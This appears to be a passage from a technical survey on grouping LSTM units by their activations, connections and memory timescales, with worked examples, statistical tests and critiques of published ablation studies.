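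One cluster contained possessive uses of "'s" but not contractions such as "it's", although the text had several. Both end in the same two characters, so the difference must come from earlier text. The model could still be relying on the spelling of the preceding word, since "it" and "that" rarely come before a possessive. The word "deck" is better evidence that the model uses context. It occurs only once in the novel, as a verb after "do not", and the state after it was most similar to the average states after "delve", "dwell", "descry", "deny" and "decide". All five start with "d", but the spelling of "deck" can't explain why they are all verbs.

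The clusters also depend on the algorithm's settings. In early experiments, Hiebert and colleagues got a separate cluster for contractions, which disappeared under their final settings. *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (2023) tested recurrent networks trained on simple artificial languages, where the correct grouping is known, and found that the choice of method and settings greatly affected how well the clusters matched that grouping. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) describes another useful test, which is to feed the network strings far longer than those in training, or slightly change its activations, and see whether it still behaves normally.

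The modal-verb cluster could depend on three units or on all 512. Comparing each unit's average value inside and outside the cluster would show which units respond to modal verbs, but finding units that respond alike across all the text requires clustering the rows.

### A procedure for grouping units

1. Split the corpus into two halves, keeping each document whole.
2. Run the first half through the model and record every unit's cell state at every token.
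3. Normalise each unit's values and compute a similarity for every pair of units.
4. Cluster the units, for example by repeatedly merging the two most similar groups.
5. Average the values in each group, first reversing any units that have the opposite sign, and write a description from the top contexts of that average.
6. On the second half, measure how similar the units still are and how often the description is right.

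Step 6 is necessary because some of the highest similarities in the first half will be due to luck.

If the analyst merges two groups in step 4 whenever their closest two units are similar, the result can be a long chain of units with little in common. For example, two units that each have a correlation of 0.7 with a third can have a correlation as low as −0.02 with each other. Using the average similarity between all the units in the two groups avoids most of this chaining.

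### How the similarity measure changes the groups

Suppose four units have these normalised values at eight positions in a novel. Units A and C track whether the text is inside a quotation, and B and D track whether the latest verb is in the present tense. The two units in each pair have opposite signs.

| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
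| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The trigger overlap of two units is the number of positions where both have activations above a threshold, here 0.5, divided by the number where at least one does.

| Pair | Correlation | Absolute correlation | Trigger overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
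| C and D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| A and C | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| B and D | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| A and D | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| B and C | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.14 |

Signed correlation groups A with B and C with D, because characters in a novel often speak in the present tense while the narrator uses the past. Trigger overlap gives the same groups. Absolute correlation groups the two quotation units, A and C, and the two tense units, B and D.

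Pairs like A and C occur in real models. *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ming, Cao et al., 2017) found that units 48 and 123 of a small LSTM responded to verbs such as "buy" and "sell", but with opposite signs. Since training sets a unit's sign arbitrarily, absolute correlation is usually the better default for an LSTM.

Absolute correlation can also merge units that do different jobs. In the Gulordava model, unit 776 stores plural subjects and unit 988 stores singular ones, so one tends to be active when the other isn't. Absolute correlation would probably group them as number units, which is a fair description of what they track. But the model relies on them for different sentences, and trigger overlap would keep them apart if the analyst counted strongly negative values as active. Absolute correlation is therefore better for finding units that carry the same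 variable, and trigger overlap for finding units that are active on the same inputs.

Overlap needs a baseline because it depends on how often the units are active. Two unrelated units that are each active half the time have an overlap of about 0.33. If each is active 1% of the time, their overlap is about 0.005.

### Selecting units with a phrase

In *LSTMVis*, the analyst chooses a phrase, and the tool selects every unit whose activation stays above a threshold throughout it. The analyst can also require the units to be below the threshold just before or after the phrase, which removes units that are active almost everywhere. The tool then searches the corpus for other stretches of text where the same units are active. It ranks these stretches by how many of the selected units are active throughout, breaks ties in favour of those with fewer other active units, and displays the top 50.

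Strobelt and colleagues tested the tool on a known structure by training an LSTM with two layers of 300 units on an artificial language of nested brackets. The brackets go up to four levels deep, and any digit between them gives the current depth. When they selected the text "(4", where several units were active, the matches were other stretches at the fourth level, of varying lengths. The same units were also active at empty brackets on that level, which contain no digit, so a response to the digit 4 would explain only some of the matches.

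Strobelt and colleagues then applied the tool to a word-level model trained on the Penn Treebank. Selecting "a very marked improvement" returned only noun phrases, many of which began with other words, and selecting a stretch that began with "has invited" returned verb phrases. They say the tool alone can't confirm a hypothesis based on matches like these, so they recorded which units were active in every multi-word phrase in a labelled part of the corpus. They then projected these patterns onto the two directions in which the patterns varied most. Noun phrases and verb phrases formed largely separate regions.

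The projection shows that the layer distinguishes noun phrases from verb phrases. It may do so by their words rather than their grammar, because noun phrases often start with words like "the" and verb phrases with words like "has". The projection also doesn't show that a fixed group of units represents noun phrases, since each phrase could activate a different set. Counting how often each unit appears in the sets for different noun phrases would test this.

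The selection rule also misses negative activations when the threshold is positive, because it counts a unit as active only above the threshold. The tool would therefore never select unit 988, which stores "singular" as a negative value. Adding a second copy of every unit with its sign reversed would fix this.

Strobelt and colleagues could rarely interpret single units in their text models, apart from a few that responded to quotation marks, brackets and commas. But in a model trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, some single units switched on at the start of a common chord progression and stayed on until it resolved. Strobelt and colleagues suggest that single units are easier to interpret when the data has more regular long-term structure. If so, groups will matter more in models of ordinary text.

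### Grouping units and words together

Ming and colleagues' tool, *RNNVis*, describes each unit by how much each word changes its cell state on average.

```
response of unit j to word w = average of (c_t − c_(t−1)) over all tokens where the word is w
```

This gives a table of units by words. The tool then uses spectral co-clustering, which groups the rows and columns at the same time, so each group of units comes with the words that affect it most. These words serve as a first description of the group.

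Ming and colleagues applied this to a word-level LSTM with two layers of 200 units, trained on the Penn Treebank, and asked for ten clusters. One word cluster contained prepositions such as "with", "for" and "by", and another modal verbs such as "would" and "could". The word clusters were easier to interpret than the unit clusters. The prepositions, for example, had strong links to two separate groups of units, so the method didn't find one group of units for prepositions.

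Averaging over contexts makes the table much smaller, but it loses information about what a unit holds. In "The boy near the cars", unit 988 changes at "boy" and then keeps its value, so its response to "near" and "the" is close to zero even though it still stores the subject's number. If a word resets a unit that is equally often at +1 and −1, the changes cancel and the average response is also zero. *RNNVis* therefore groups units by what changes them, while correlation across tokens groups them by the values they hold.

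A second case study used a sentiment classifier with 50 gated recurrent units, trained on Yelp reviews. Ming and colleagues set the number of clusters to two. One cluster responded positively to words such as "never" and "not", and the other to words such as "love" and "awesome". In a retrained version, units that responded negatively to "worst" always responded positively to "excellent". The two clusters may therefore represent one sentiment variable with opposite signs, like units A and C. Clustering by absolute correlation would probably have merged them.

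Strongly negative words such as "bad" and "worst" were missing from the first model's clusters. This led the researchers to find that the training data had about three positive reviews for every negative one. After they balanced the data and retrained the model, the missing words appeared in the clusters and test accuracy rose from 88.6% to 91.9%.

### Grouping neurons by their top sentences

In *Exploratory Model Analysis Using Data-Driven Neuron Representations*, Oba, Yoshinaga and Toyoda (2021) grouped neurons by the sentences that activate them most. They studied BERT, a transformer, but the method needs only text and activations.

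1. Run 82 million sentences from six corpora through the model, and average each neuron's activation over the tokens in each sentence.
2. Keep the 10,000 sentences that activate each neuron most.
3. Represent each sentence by the average of its word vectors, and each neuron by the average of its 10,000 sentences.
4. Cluster the neurons using these averages.

Some individual neurons had clear preferences. For one neuron, 82% of the sentences that activated it most strongly came from social media, which made up only about 2% of the text. The groups were less clear. To test whether neurons in the same layer respond to similar text, Oba and colleagues divided BERT's 9,216 neurons into 12 clusters and paired each cluster with one of the 12 layers, choosing the pairing with the best overall match. 15.9% of neurons fell in the cluster paired with their own layer, compared with 9.6% in a version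 of BERT with random weights.

So training made neurons in the same layer respond to slightly more similar sentences, but the test doesn't show that any cluster has a function. The sentence vectors also ignore word order, so two neurons that respond to different grammatical patterns in texts on the same topic would look alike. Bolukbasi and colleagues' work on BERT is another reason for caution, because even random directions had top sentences with a common theme.

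An analyst could adapt the method to an LSTM by replacing whole sentences with the text leading up to each peak in a unit's activation. Oba and colleagues also offer a way to decide how much text is enough. In a run on Wikipedia, the lists of top sentences were 96% complete after about two million sentences, though the lists took longer to settle for neurons that responded to something rare, such as mentions of the United States.

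### Correlations that arise by chance

Two units that change slowly can be highly correlated even if they are unrelated. When both hold their values for long stretches, a sample of 10,000 tokens contains only a few hundred independent observations. *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation* (Afyouni, Smith and Nichols, 2019) describes a correction for this that Bartlett proposed in 1935.

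```
effective number of tokens = N × (1 − r₁r₂) / (1 + r₁r₂)
```

Here N is the actual number of tokens, and r₁ and r₂ are the two units' lag-one autocorrelations (the correlation between a unit's values at consecutive tokens). The table applies the formula to 10,000 tokens. Its last column gives the range that would contain about 95% of the correlations between unrelated units.

| Autocorrelation of both units | Effective tokens | Chance correlations |
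|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | −0.02 to 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 1,050 | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| 0.95 | 512 | −0.09 to 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 100 | −0.20 to 0.20 |

If both units have an autocorrelation of 0.95, an analyst who treats all 10,000 tokens as independent will find a "significant" correlation in about 66% of unrelated pairs instead of the intended 5%. An autocorrelation of 0.95 is not extreme for an LSTM. A unit whose forget gate stays at 0.95 and which writes unrelated values at each token has this autocorrelation, and its half-life is only 13.5 tokens. The problem affects only pairs in which both units change slowly, because the product of their autocorrelations, r₁r₂, is close to zero if either unit changes quickly.

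Afyouni and colleagues show the effect in brain scans. They compared activity in one region of one person's brain with activity in 114 regions of another person's, which should be unrelated. The uncorrected test found significant correlations for about 35% of the regions, while their corrected test found 2.6%. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* also warns that slow drift in recordings can produce "nonsense correlations" between unrelated signals.

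Bartlett's formula assumes that each value depends only on the one before it plus random noise. Cell states often violate this, for example when a gate holds a value until a closing quotation mark and then erases it. Comparing the real correlation with correlations from time-shifted data avoids that assumption. Shuffling the tokens would be simpler, but it destroys the autocorrelation, which makes chance correlations look much smaller than they are.

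*A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* (Yuan and Shou, 2024) describes a version with a proven limit on false positives.

1. Remove r tokens from each end of the first unit's record.
2. Slide the second unit's record against it by every shift from −r to r, and compute the similarity at each shift.
3. Count the shifts, including zero, at which the similarity is at least as high as it is at zero. Call this number K.
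4. Compute u = K / (r + 1) and treat it like a p-value.

If r is 99 and the similarity is highest at zero, u is 1/100, or 0.01. This formula is stricter than dividing K by the total number of shifts, 2r + 1. Neighbouring shifts give almost the same data, and Yuan and Shou's proof works only with the stricter formula. The test works with any similarity measure, including absolute correlation and trigger overlap. It requires the second unit's statistical behaviour to stay the same over time, so a corpus that changes from fiction to source code halfway through would be unsuitable.

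Testing every pair this way is impractical. With a Bonferroni correction, keeping the chance of any false positive among 210,925 pairs below 5% would require r to be about 4.2 million tokens. A better approach is to form the groups on the first half of the corpus and test only those groups on the second. A rough check on the whole clustering is to shift each unit's activations by a different large number of tokens and cluster again. If the shifted data gives groups as large and tight as the real ones, the real ones aren't credible.

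Passing these tests is only weak evidence that units belong together. All the units in a layer process the same text, and each one's output feeds into the others' gates, so most pairs are probably related to some degree. With enough text, even a tiny correlation will be statistically significant. The size of the correlation on new text matters more than its p-value.

### Other corpora, other training runs and joint ablation

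A real correlation may still come from the corpus. In the four-unit example, A and B correlate because of how novelists use tense. In a novel narrated in the present tense, that correlation should mostly disappear, while A and C should still match perfectly. Repeating the clustering on a second kind of text is therefore a good way to separate units that track the same thing from units that track different things that often occur together.

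Retraining the model from different random starting weights tests whether the group appears in only one network. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, applied this test to single neurons in transformers by comparing five existing versions of GPT-2, trained from different random seeds, on 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron in one version, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the others, and subtracted the highest correlation with random mixtures of neurons. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.3%) in the medium-sized model exceeded 0.5 on this measure, compared with about 4% in the small model.

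An LSTM analyst could use the same baseline, but with absolute correlations, for the reason given for Dalvi and colleagues' cross-model method. Groups could still recur across models despite Gurnee and colleagues' low figures. One LSTM might track quotations with three units and another with five, so few individual units would match well. Comparing each group's average signal, with the signs aligned, would detect the match between the groups.

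Neither check shows whether the model uses the group. Testing this requires ablating the group's units together, comparing the effect with that of ablating random sets of units, and using a measurement that fits the group's description. For a quotation group, the measurement could be the probability the model gives to the closing mark at the end of each quotation.

Published groupings have passed few of these checks. Hiebert and colleagues clustered text from the model's own training data and report none of the checks. Strobelt and colleagues followed up their noun-phrase pattern only with other phrases from the same corpus. Ming and colleagues found a similar split between positive and negative words after retraining their sentiment model, but this is a partial check because the training data had also changed. Oba and colleagues compared their clusters with those from an untrained model,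 but didn't test whether the clusters recur in a second trained model.

None of these four studies removed a group from the network. Lakretz and colleagues removed their short-range number units together, and Chien and colleagues removed two groups chosen for their memory length and connections, but neither study formed its groups by clustering responses to text. No LSTM study seems to have run every check on the same groups, though one may exist, especially among recent work. The amount of computation is unlikely to be the obstacle for a model with a few hundred units, since only the check across training runs requires training new models.

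## Grouping units by memory length and connections

Analysts can also group units by how long they keep information and by their connection weights, regardless of what activates them. Two units that respond to different words might both keep information for twenty tokens or have strong weights to the same gates. Chien and colleagues used both properties to find two groups of units in the second layer of the Gulordava model, then removed each group to see what it contributed.

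### Measuring memory by replacing the context

The measure of memory length used for LSTM units is adapted from brain research. *Constructing and forgetting temporal context in the human cerebral cortex* (Chien and Honey, 2020) played two groups of people the same part of a story after different beginnings, and measured how long each brain region took to respond similarly in both groups.

1. Take a long sentence from *Anna Karenina* with ", and" in the middle, more than 10 words before it and more than 25 after it.
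2. Run the sentence and record every unit at each word after the "and".
3. Replace the first part with a passage from elsewhere in the novel and run the sentence again. Do this with 30 random passages.
4. At each word of the second part, average the absolute difference between the unit's values in the original and altered runs.
5. Fit a logistic curve to these differences and find how many words it takes to fall by half. This is the unit's timescale.

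```
Y(x) = L / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀))) + d
```

Here x is the number of words since the shared text began, L is the height of the drop, k is its steepness, x₀ is its midpoint, and d is the level at which the difference settles. The second part of the sentence is the same in every run, so any difference remaining there must come from the earlier text.

Chien and colleagues used 77 sentences and excluded 15 of the 650 units, one because the curve fitted badly and 14 because the difference was zero before the shared text began or grew once it started. Of the other 635, about 70% had timescales below 3 words and about 13% had timescales above 7. Some of the slowest still showed a large difference after 20 words. The third layer of Hahn and Baroni's character-level model had a similar distribution. Over 63% of its units had timescales below 3 characters, fewer than 15% were above 10, and the slowest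 took 50.

The timescales were fairly stable. They had a correlation of 0.82 with timescales measured on Wikipedia sentences, and 0.83 with timescales measured by splitting sentences after the 15th token instead of at ", and". But when a full stop separated the two parts, most units had timescales near zero. The Wikipedia test set consists of unrelated sentences. If the training text does too, remembering anything past a full stop would not have improved the model's predictions, and an LSTM trained on continuous text might behave differently.

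In another test, Chien and colleagues shuffled the words of the first part instead of replacing them. Most units had similar timescales either way, which the researchers take as a sign that units mostly retain which words occurred, whatever their order. This is hard to accept, because a unit that stored only which words occurred would show no difference between the original and the shuffled text, which contain the same words. The timescale also doesn't measure the size of a difference, so it can't show how much word order matters.

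Several units, almost all slow, had longer timescales after replacement than after shuffling. Chien and colleagues suggest that these units need coherent text to maintain their memory, and recommend them for future studies of syntax. The units may instead track the topic, which changes when the words are replaced but not when they are shuffled.

### Why the number units seem to forget quickly

The syntax unit, 1150, had a timescale of about 7 words and ranked 64th of 635. The number units, 776 and 988, had timescales of only about 3 words and ranked 129th, although they carry a subject's number to its verb across phrases such as "near the cars".

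The likely explanation is that the measurement starts at ", and", where remembering the first subject's number is least useful. By then the model has usually processed the first clause's verb. A new subject often follows within a few words, and the number units should then replace their old value.

Averaging over sentences makes this harder to see. Suppose a unit keeps its value perfectly until the next subject, and that in ten sentences this subject is the second word after "and" in four, the third word in two, the fifth in two and the ninth in two.

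| Words after "and" | Sentences in which the old value survives | Average difference left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 6 | 60% |
| 3 | 4 | 40% |
| 5 | 2 | 20% |
| 9 | 0 | 0% |

The average falls below half at the third word, although the unit never forgets gradually and holds its value for eight words in two sentences. The curve looks like slow decay, but it reflects how soon new subjects arrive. The half-life formula has a similar weakness when applied to a unit's average forget gate.

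A better test for the number units would start between the subject and the verb. The analyst could run the model on "The boys near the old gate" and "The boy near the old gate" and compare the units' activations from "near" onwards. If the difference stays large until the verb, the units have a long memory for number, even though their memory for earlier text in general is short.

The measure also ignores the size of the difference. A unit whose difference falls from 0.02 to 0.01 in ten words gets the same timescale as one whose difference falls from 2 to 1 in ten words. The fit can also be unreliable for the slowest units. The published formula uses the point where the curve reaches (Y(0) − Y(24)) / 2. If a unit still has more than a third of its initial difference at word 24, the curve doesn't reach that value within the measured text.

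### Finding the controller units

Chien and colleagues then asked whether units with long memories also have more influence on other units. For each unit, they took the 1,300 weights from its hidden activation to the input and forget gates of its layer, and called a weight strong if it was more than 5 standard deviations from the mean of that unit's weights. This gave 258 strong weights out of 845,000.

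Units with longer timescales had more strong weights (r = 0.31), and the correlation was similar when the cutoff for a strong weight was set at 3 or 4. This accounts for only about 10% of the variation, so many units don't fit the trend. Unit 1150 had the most strong weights, and most of them went to units with medium or long timescales, which fits its proposed role as a controller of the number units.

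To look for a group, they treated the 258 largest weights in the layer as links in a network and applied k-core analysis. This method repeatedly removes units with fewer than k links until every remaining unit has at least k links to other remaining units. For example, suppose A, B, C and D are all linked to each other, E is linked to A and B, and F is linked only to E. If k is 3, the method first removes F, which has one link. That leaves E with only two links, so the method removes E as well, and A, B, C and D remain.

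| k | Units removed | Units left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| 2 | F | A, B, C, D, E |
| 3 | F, then E | A, B, C, D |
| 4 | all | none |

The main core is the set of units that remain at the highest k for which any units remain. In this example, it is units A to D. In the Gulordava model, the highest k was 5, and the main core contained nine units, many with medium or long timescales. Chien and colleagues tentatively named the units in this core controller units.

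With 258 links among 650 units, each unit has about 0.8 links on average, so randomly placed links would almost never produce a core with k = 5. This comparison is weak because a few units with unusually large weights could form a dense core simply by having many links. A better test would randomly rewire the network while keeping each unit's number of links, then count how often a core this dense appears. Chien and colleagues don't report such a test.

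A unit with large outgoing weights can also have little effect on other units if its output gate is nearly always closed. Multiplying each weight by the sending unit's largest activation, as Lakretz and colleagues did, would improve the network analysis.

### Finding the integrator units

Chien and colleagues found the other group by mapping the units' connection patterns. They compared the full set of weights from each unit to the gates using multidimensional scaling, which places items on a flat map so that similar ones lie close together. The controller units were near the edge and far apart, so their connection patterns differed from each other's and from those of most units. Several units with very long timescales were near the centre, so their patterns were close to the average. The researchers called ten of these long-timescale units "integrator units".

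The selection shows that these units have long memories and ordinary connections, but not that they combine information over many words, which is what the name suggests. A unit with uniformly small weights might also land near the centre. The group's boundary is also less clear than that of the controllers, because k-core analysis gives a definite list of units, while here the analyst must choose how close to the centre a unit has to be.

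### Removing each group

Chien and colleagues removed the nine controllers and the ten integrators separately and compared the effect of each removal with that of removing the same number of random units from the same layer. They measured the change in the probability of the correct next word in 100 batches of Wikipedia text, each 1,000 tokens long. A negative effect size (Cohen's d) in the table means removing the group lowered that probability more than removing random units did.

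| Units removed | Tokens tested | Effect size | Damage compared with random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers | all | −4.85 | more |
| Integrators | all | 2.50 | less |
| Controllers | last in each sentence | 0.67 | less |
| Integrators | last in each sentence | −0.34 | more |

The researchers expected integrators to matter most late in a sentence, when there is more earlier text to draw on. Controllers had the larger effect over all tokens, but integrators had the larger effect on final tokens, and the researchers conclude that the two groups have distinct roles. The result for controllers over all tokens is convincing evidence that these nine units matter more than the random units used for comparison. The evidence for integrators is much weaker, because their effect on final tokens has a p-value of 0.017, which would not pass a Bonferroni correction for the four comparisons in the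 table (0.05 / 4 = 0.0125).

The effect sizes −4.85 and −0.34 are not on the same scale. Cohen's d divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the values, and each value here is the average of a whole batch. Averages over 1,000 tokens vary little, so a small change in the probabilities can give a very large d. If the tokens were independent, an effect of −4.85 between batches would be only about −0.15 between single tokens. The −0.34 for final tokens comes from noisier averages, over perhaps 40 tokens per batch. Reporting the average change in probability would make the comparison much clearer.

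The researchers also don't specify how many random sets they drew. If they removed the same random units in every batch, the p-values show that the result holds for other text, but not that it would hold for other random units. Lakretz and colleagues' comparison with 1,000 random sets avoids this problem. A stricter control would draw the random sets from other units with long timescales, to test whether the integrators differ from long-timescale units in general. About 80 units had timescales above 7 words, enough to draw many sets of ten.

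Sentence position is also a rough guide to where the model needs a long memory. The last word of "He shook his head" depends mostly on the two words before it, while a verb in the middle of a sentence may depend on a distant subject. An analyst could instead compare the model's predictions given the full context with its predictions given only the last seven words, and pick the tokens where the full context helps most. If integrators carry long-range information, removing them should worsen predictions most on those tokens.

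Chien and colleagues call this ablation preliminary and say that almost all of the long-timescale units have no known function. An analyst can use the groups to choose which units to study next. A reasonable start would be to read the contexts that most activate the integrators and replace earlier words one at a time.

### The same analysis in other models

Chien and colleagues repeated the analysis on three other language models. The table shows which findings recurred; r is the correlation between a unit's timescale and its number of strong weights.

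| Model | Only a small share of slow units | r | Core units at the edge of the map | Slow units at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level LSTM, 650 units per layer | yes | 0.31 | yes | yes |
| Character-level LSTM, 1,024 units per layer | yes | 0.24 | yes | no |
| Word-level LSTM, 100 units per layer | yes | −0.05 | yes | yes |
| Word-level GRU, 650 units per layer | yes | −0.10 | yes | no |

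All four models had a small set of slow units, and their core units had distinctive connection patterns, but memory length was linked to connections in only two of the models. The lack of a link in the 100-unit LSTM is hard to explain by its small number of units, because a correlation of −0.05 across 100 units has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.24 to 0.15, which excludes the 0.31 found in the larger model.

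The GRU is a weaker counterexample because Chien and colleagues did not tune its training. Its perplexity was 118, compared with 52 for the Gulordava model, the best of 68 versions with different settings. An earlier version of the GRU, with a perplexity of about 350, had even fewer slow units, so these units seem to develop gradually during training. The 100-unit LSTM was also worse than the original, with a perplexity of 99. Strong connections from slow units may therefore appear only in larger or better-trained models, but two models that differ in several ways are not enough to tell.

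Chien and colleagues suggest that integrator units may be a common feature of LSTMs but not of GRUs. This seems premature, since their character-level LSTM had none. They report no ablations for the other three models, so the evidence that controllers and integrators play different roles comes from a single network.

### Setting each unit's memory in advance

Mahto and colleagues assigned timescales to units before training, rather than measuring them in a finished model. They fixed each unit's forget-gate bias to give the unit a chosen decay time T, which is about 1.4 half-lives, and gave its input-gate bias the opposite sign.

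```
b_f = −ln(e^(1/T) − 1)        b_i = −b_f
```

A decay time of 3 words gives a forget constant of 0.93, and one of 300 words gives 5.70. The assigned decay times correlated strongly with those estimated from the gates on real text, so the units' actual memory did not drift much from its assigned values, even though the gates' other weights could still change during training. When the researchers removed a word from the input, the resulting difference in the cell states also lasted longer in units with longer assigned times. This experiment, which is similar to context replacement, confirms that the gate constants control how long the units retain information.

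The assigned times came from a theory about language. On average, the statistical dependence between two words falls with the distance between them as a power law, which over long distances is much slower than exponential decay. A single LSTM unit's memory decays roughly exponentially, but a mixture of fast and slow units can approximate a power law. Mahto and colleagues show that the decay times in the right mixture follow an inverse gamma distribution.

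```
P(T) = T^(−d−1) e^(−1/T) / Γ(d)

average of e^(−t/T) over this distribution = (t + 1)^(−d)
```

Here d sets how fast the dependence falls, and Γ(d) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With d = 0.56, the mixture keeps 28% of its initial value after 9 words and 7.6% after 99. A single unit that also keeps 28% after 9 words would keep less than a millionth after 99.

An ordinary LSTM trained on the Penn Treebank had decay times that fit this type of distribution, with more than 90% below 10 words. When Mahto and colleagues trained the same design on artificial text in which each word depended only on the previous one, the decay times clustered around half a word. The spread of memory lengths therefore seems to depend on the training text as well as the design.

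In the new model, units in the first layer had decay times of 3 or 4 words. The second layer had 1,150 units with decay times drawn from the theoretical distribution. Four-fifths of these were below 20 words, and the rest ranged into the thousands. The third layer could learn its own decay times. Perplexity on the Penn Treebank fell from 61.4 to 59.7, and most of the improvement came from rare words.

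| Occurrences of the word in training | Ordinary LSTM | Assigned decay times |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | 6.82 | 6.84 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 27.77 | 27.14 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 184.19 | 176.11 |
| Under 100 | 2,252.50 | 2,100.89 |

To see which units were responsible, Mahto and colleagues sorted the second layer's units by decay time and removed 50 at a time. Removing units with decay times of 20 to 300 words hurt predictions of rare words the most. Units with decay times of 5 to 10 words mattered most for moderately common words, and units with decay times below one word mattered most for the most common words. The pattern was similar on a second corpus and in a model trained with an older version of the software.

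This is better evidence of a division of labour than the controller and integrator results, because each group of 50 units serves as a control for the others, and different groups affect different words. But the researchers built the division of memory into this model, so the units of an ordinary LSTM may not specialise as clearly. Word frequency is also only a proxy for whether predicting a word requires a long memory. Rare words often depend on the topic, but the rare second word of a fixed expression can be easy to predict from the first.

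The result suggests the more specific hypothesis that the integrators carry topic information useful for predicting rare words. In their ablation, Chien and colleagues grouped tokens by position in the sentence. Grouping the same tokens by word frequency would test the hypothesis without new training. Comparing rare words that have already appeared in the passage with equally rare new ones would show whether the ablation's effect depends on topic.

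### Later uses of the two methods

Researchers from both projects later worked together on a different forget gate. In *Slower is Better* (Chien, Turek and colleagues, 2021), each unit learns a number p, and the fraction of a stored value that remains n tokens after the unit's last reset is (n + 1)^(−p). With p = 0.3, a unit still has 20% of its value after 200 tokens, whereas a constant forget gate of 0.97 leaves 0.2%. In a task that required the model to repeat ten symbols after a long and variable delay, a small subset of units held the information until it was needed. An analyst can use p to identify units that are likely to have long memories and then check what they store. Standard LSTMs don't have this gate, so the method doesn't help with existing models.

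Researchers have reused the assigned decay times mostly in neuroscience. Jain, Vo and colleagues used the LSTM's units to predict brain activity in six people listening to stories (*Interpretable multi-timescale models for predicting fMRI responses to continuous natural speech*, 2020). They estimated the timescale of each small brain region from the units that best predicted its activity.

```
ln(timescale of region) = sum of (weight² × ln T) / sum of weight²
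```

If units with decay times of 4 and 100 words have equal weight, the region's estimated timescale is 20 words. The estimates were short in the auditory cortex and longer in parts of the parietal and prefrontal cortex, broadly in line with earlier experiments that scrambled speech. *Mapping the timescales of language representations in the cerebellum* (LeBel, Jain and colleagues) applied the same approach. *A unifying computational account of temporal context effects in language* (Vo, Jain and colleagues, 2023) simulated published brain experiments with a multi-timescale recurrent network and reproduced many, but not all, effects of earlier context. These studies use a unit's known memory length to learn about brains, so they offer little evidence about what the unit does for the language model.

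A related measure could help with the number units. Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, swapped one word at a time and measured how much each unit's activation changed at later positions in three transformers. Unlike context replacement, their method can track the position of the swapped word and the position of the measurement separately. They found that in later layers, a word's influence dropped at the boundary between sentences, even with punctuation and capital letters removed. Averaging over all positions would have hidden that drop.

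Skrill and Norman-Haignere did not study how units within a layer differ, and they suggest comparing transformers with recurrent networks in future work. In an LSTM, an analyst could swap "boy" for "boys", measure how each unit's activation changes at later words, and align the results by the position of the next subject. If the difference in a unit that tracks grammatical number stays constant until that subject and then disappears, the unit's memory ends with the clause, regardless of the clause's length.
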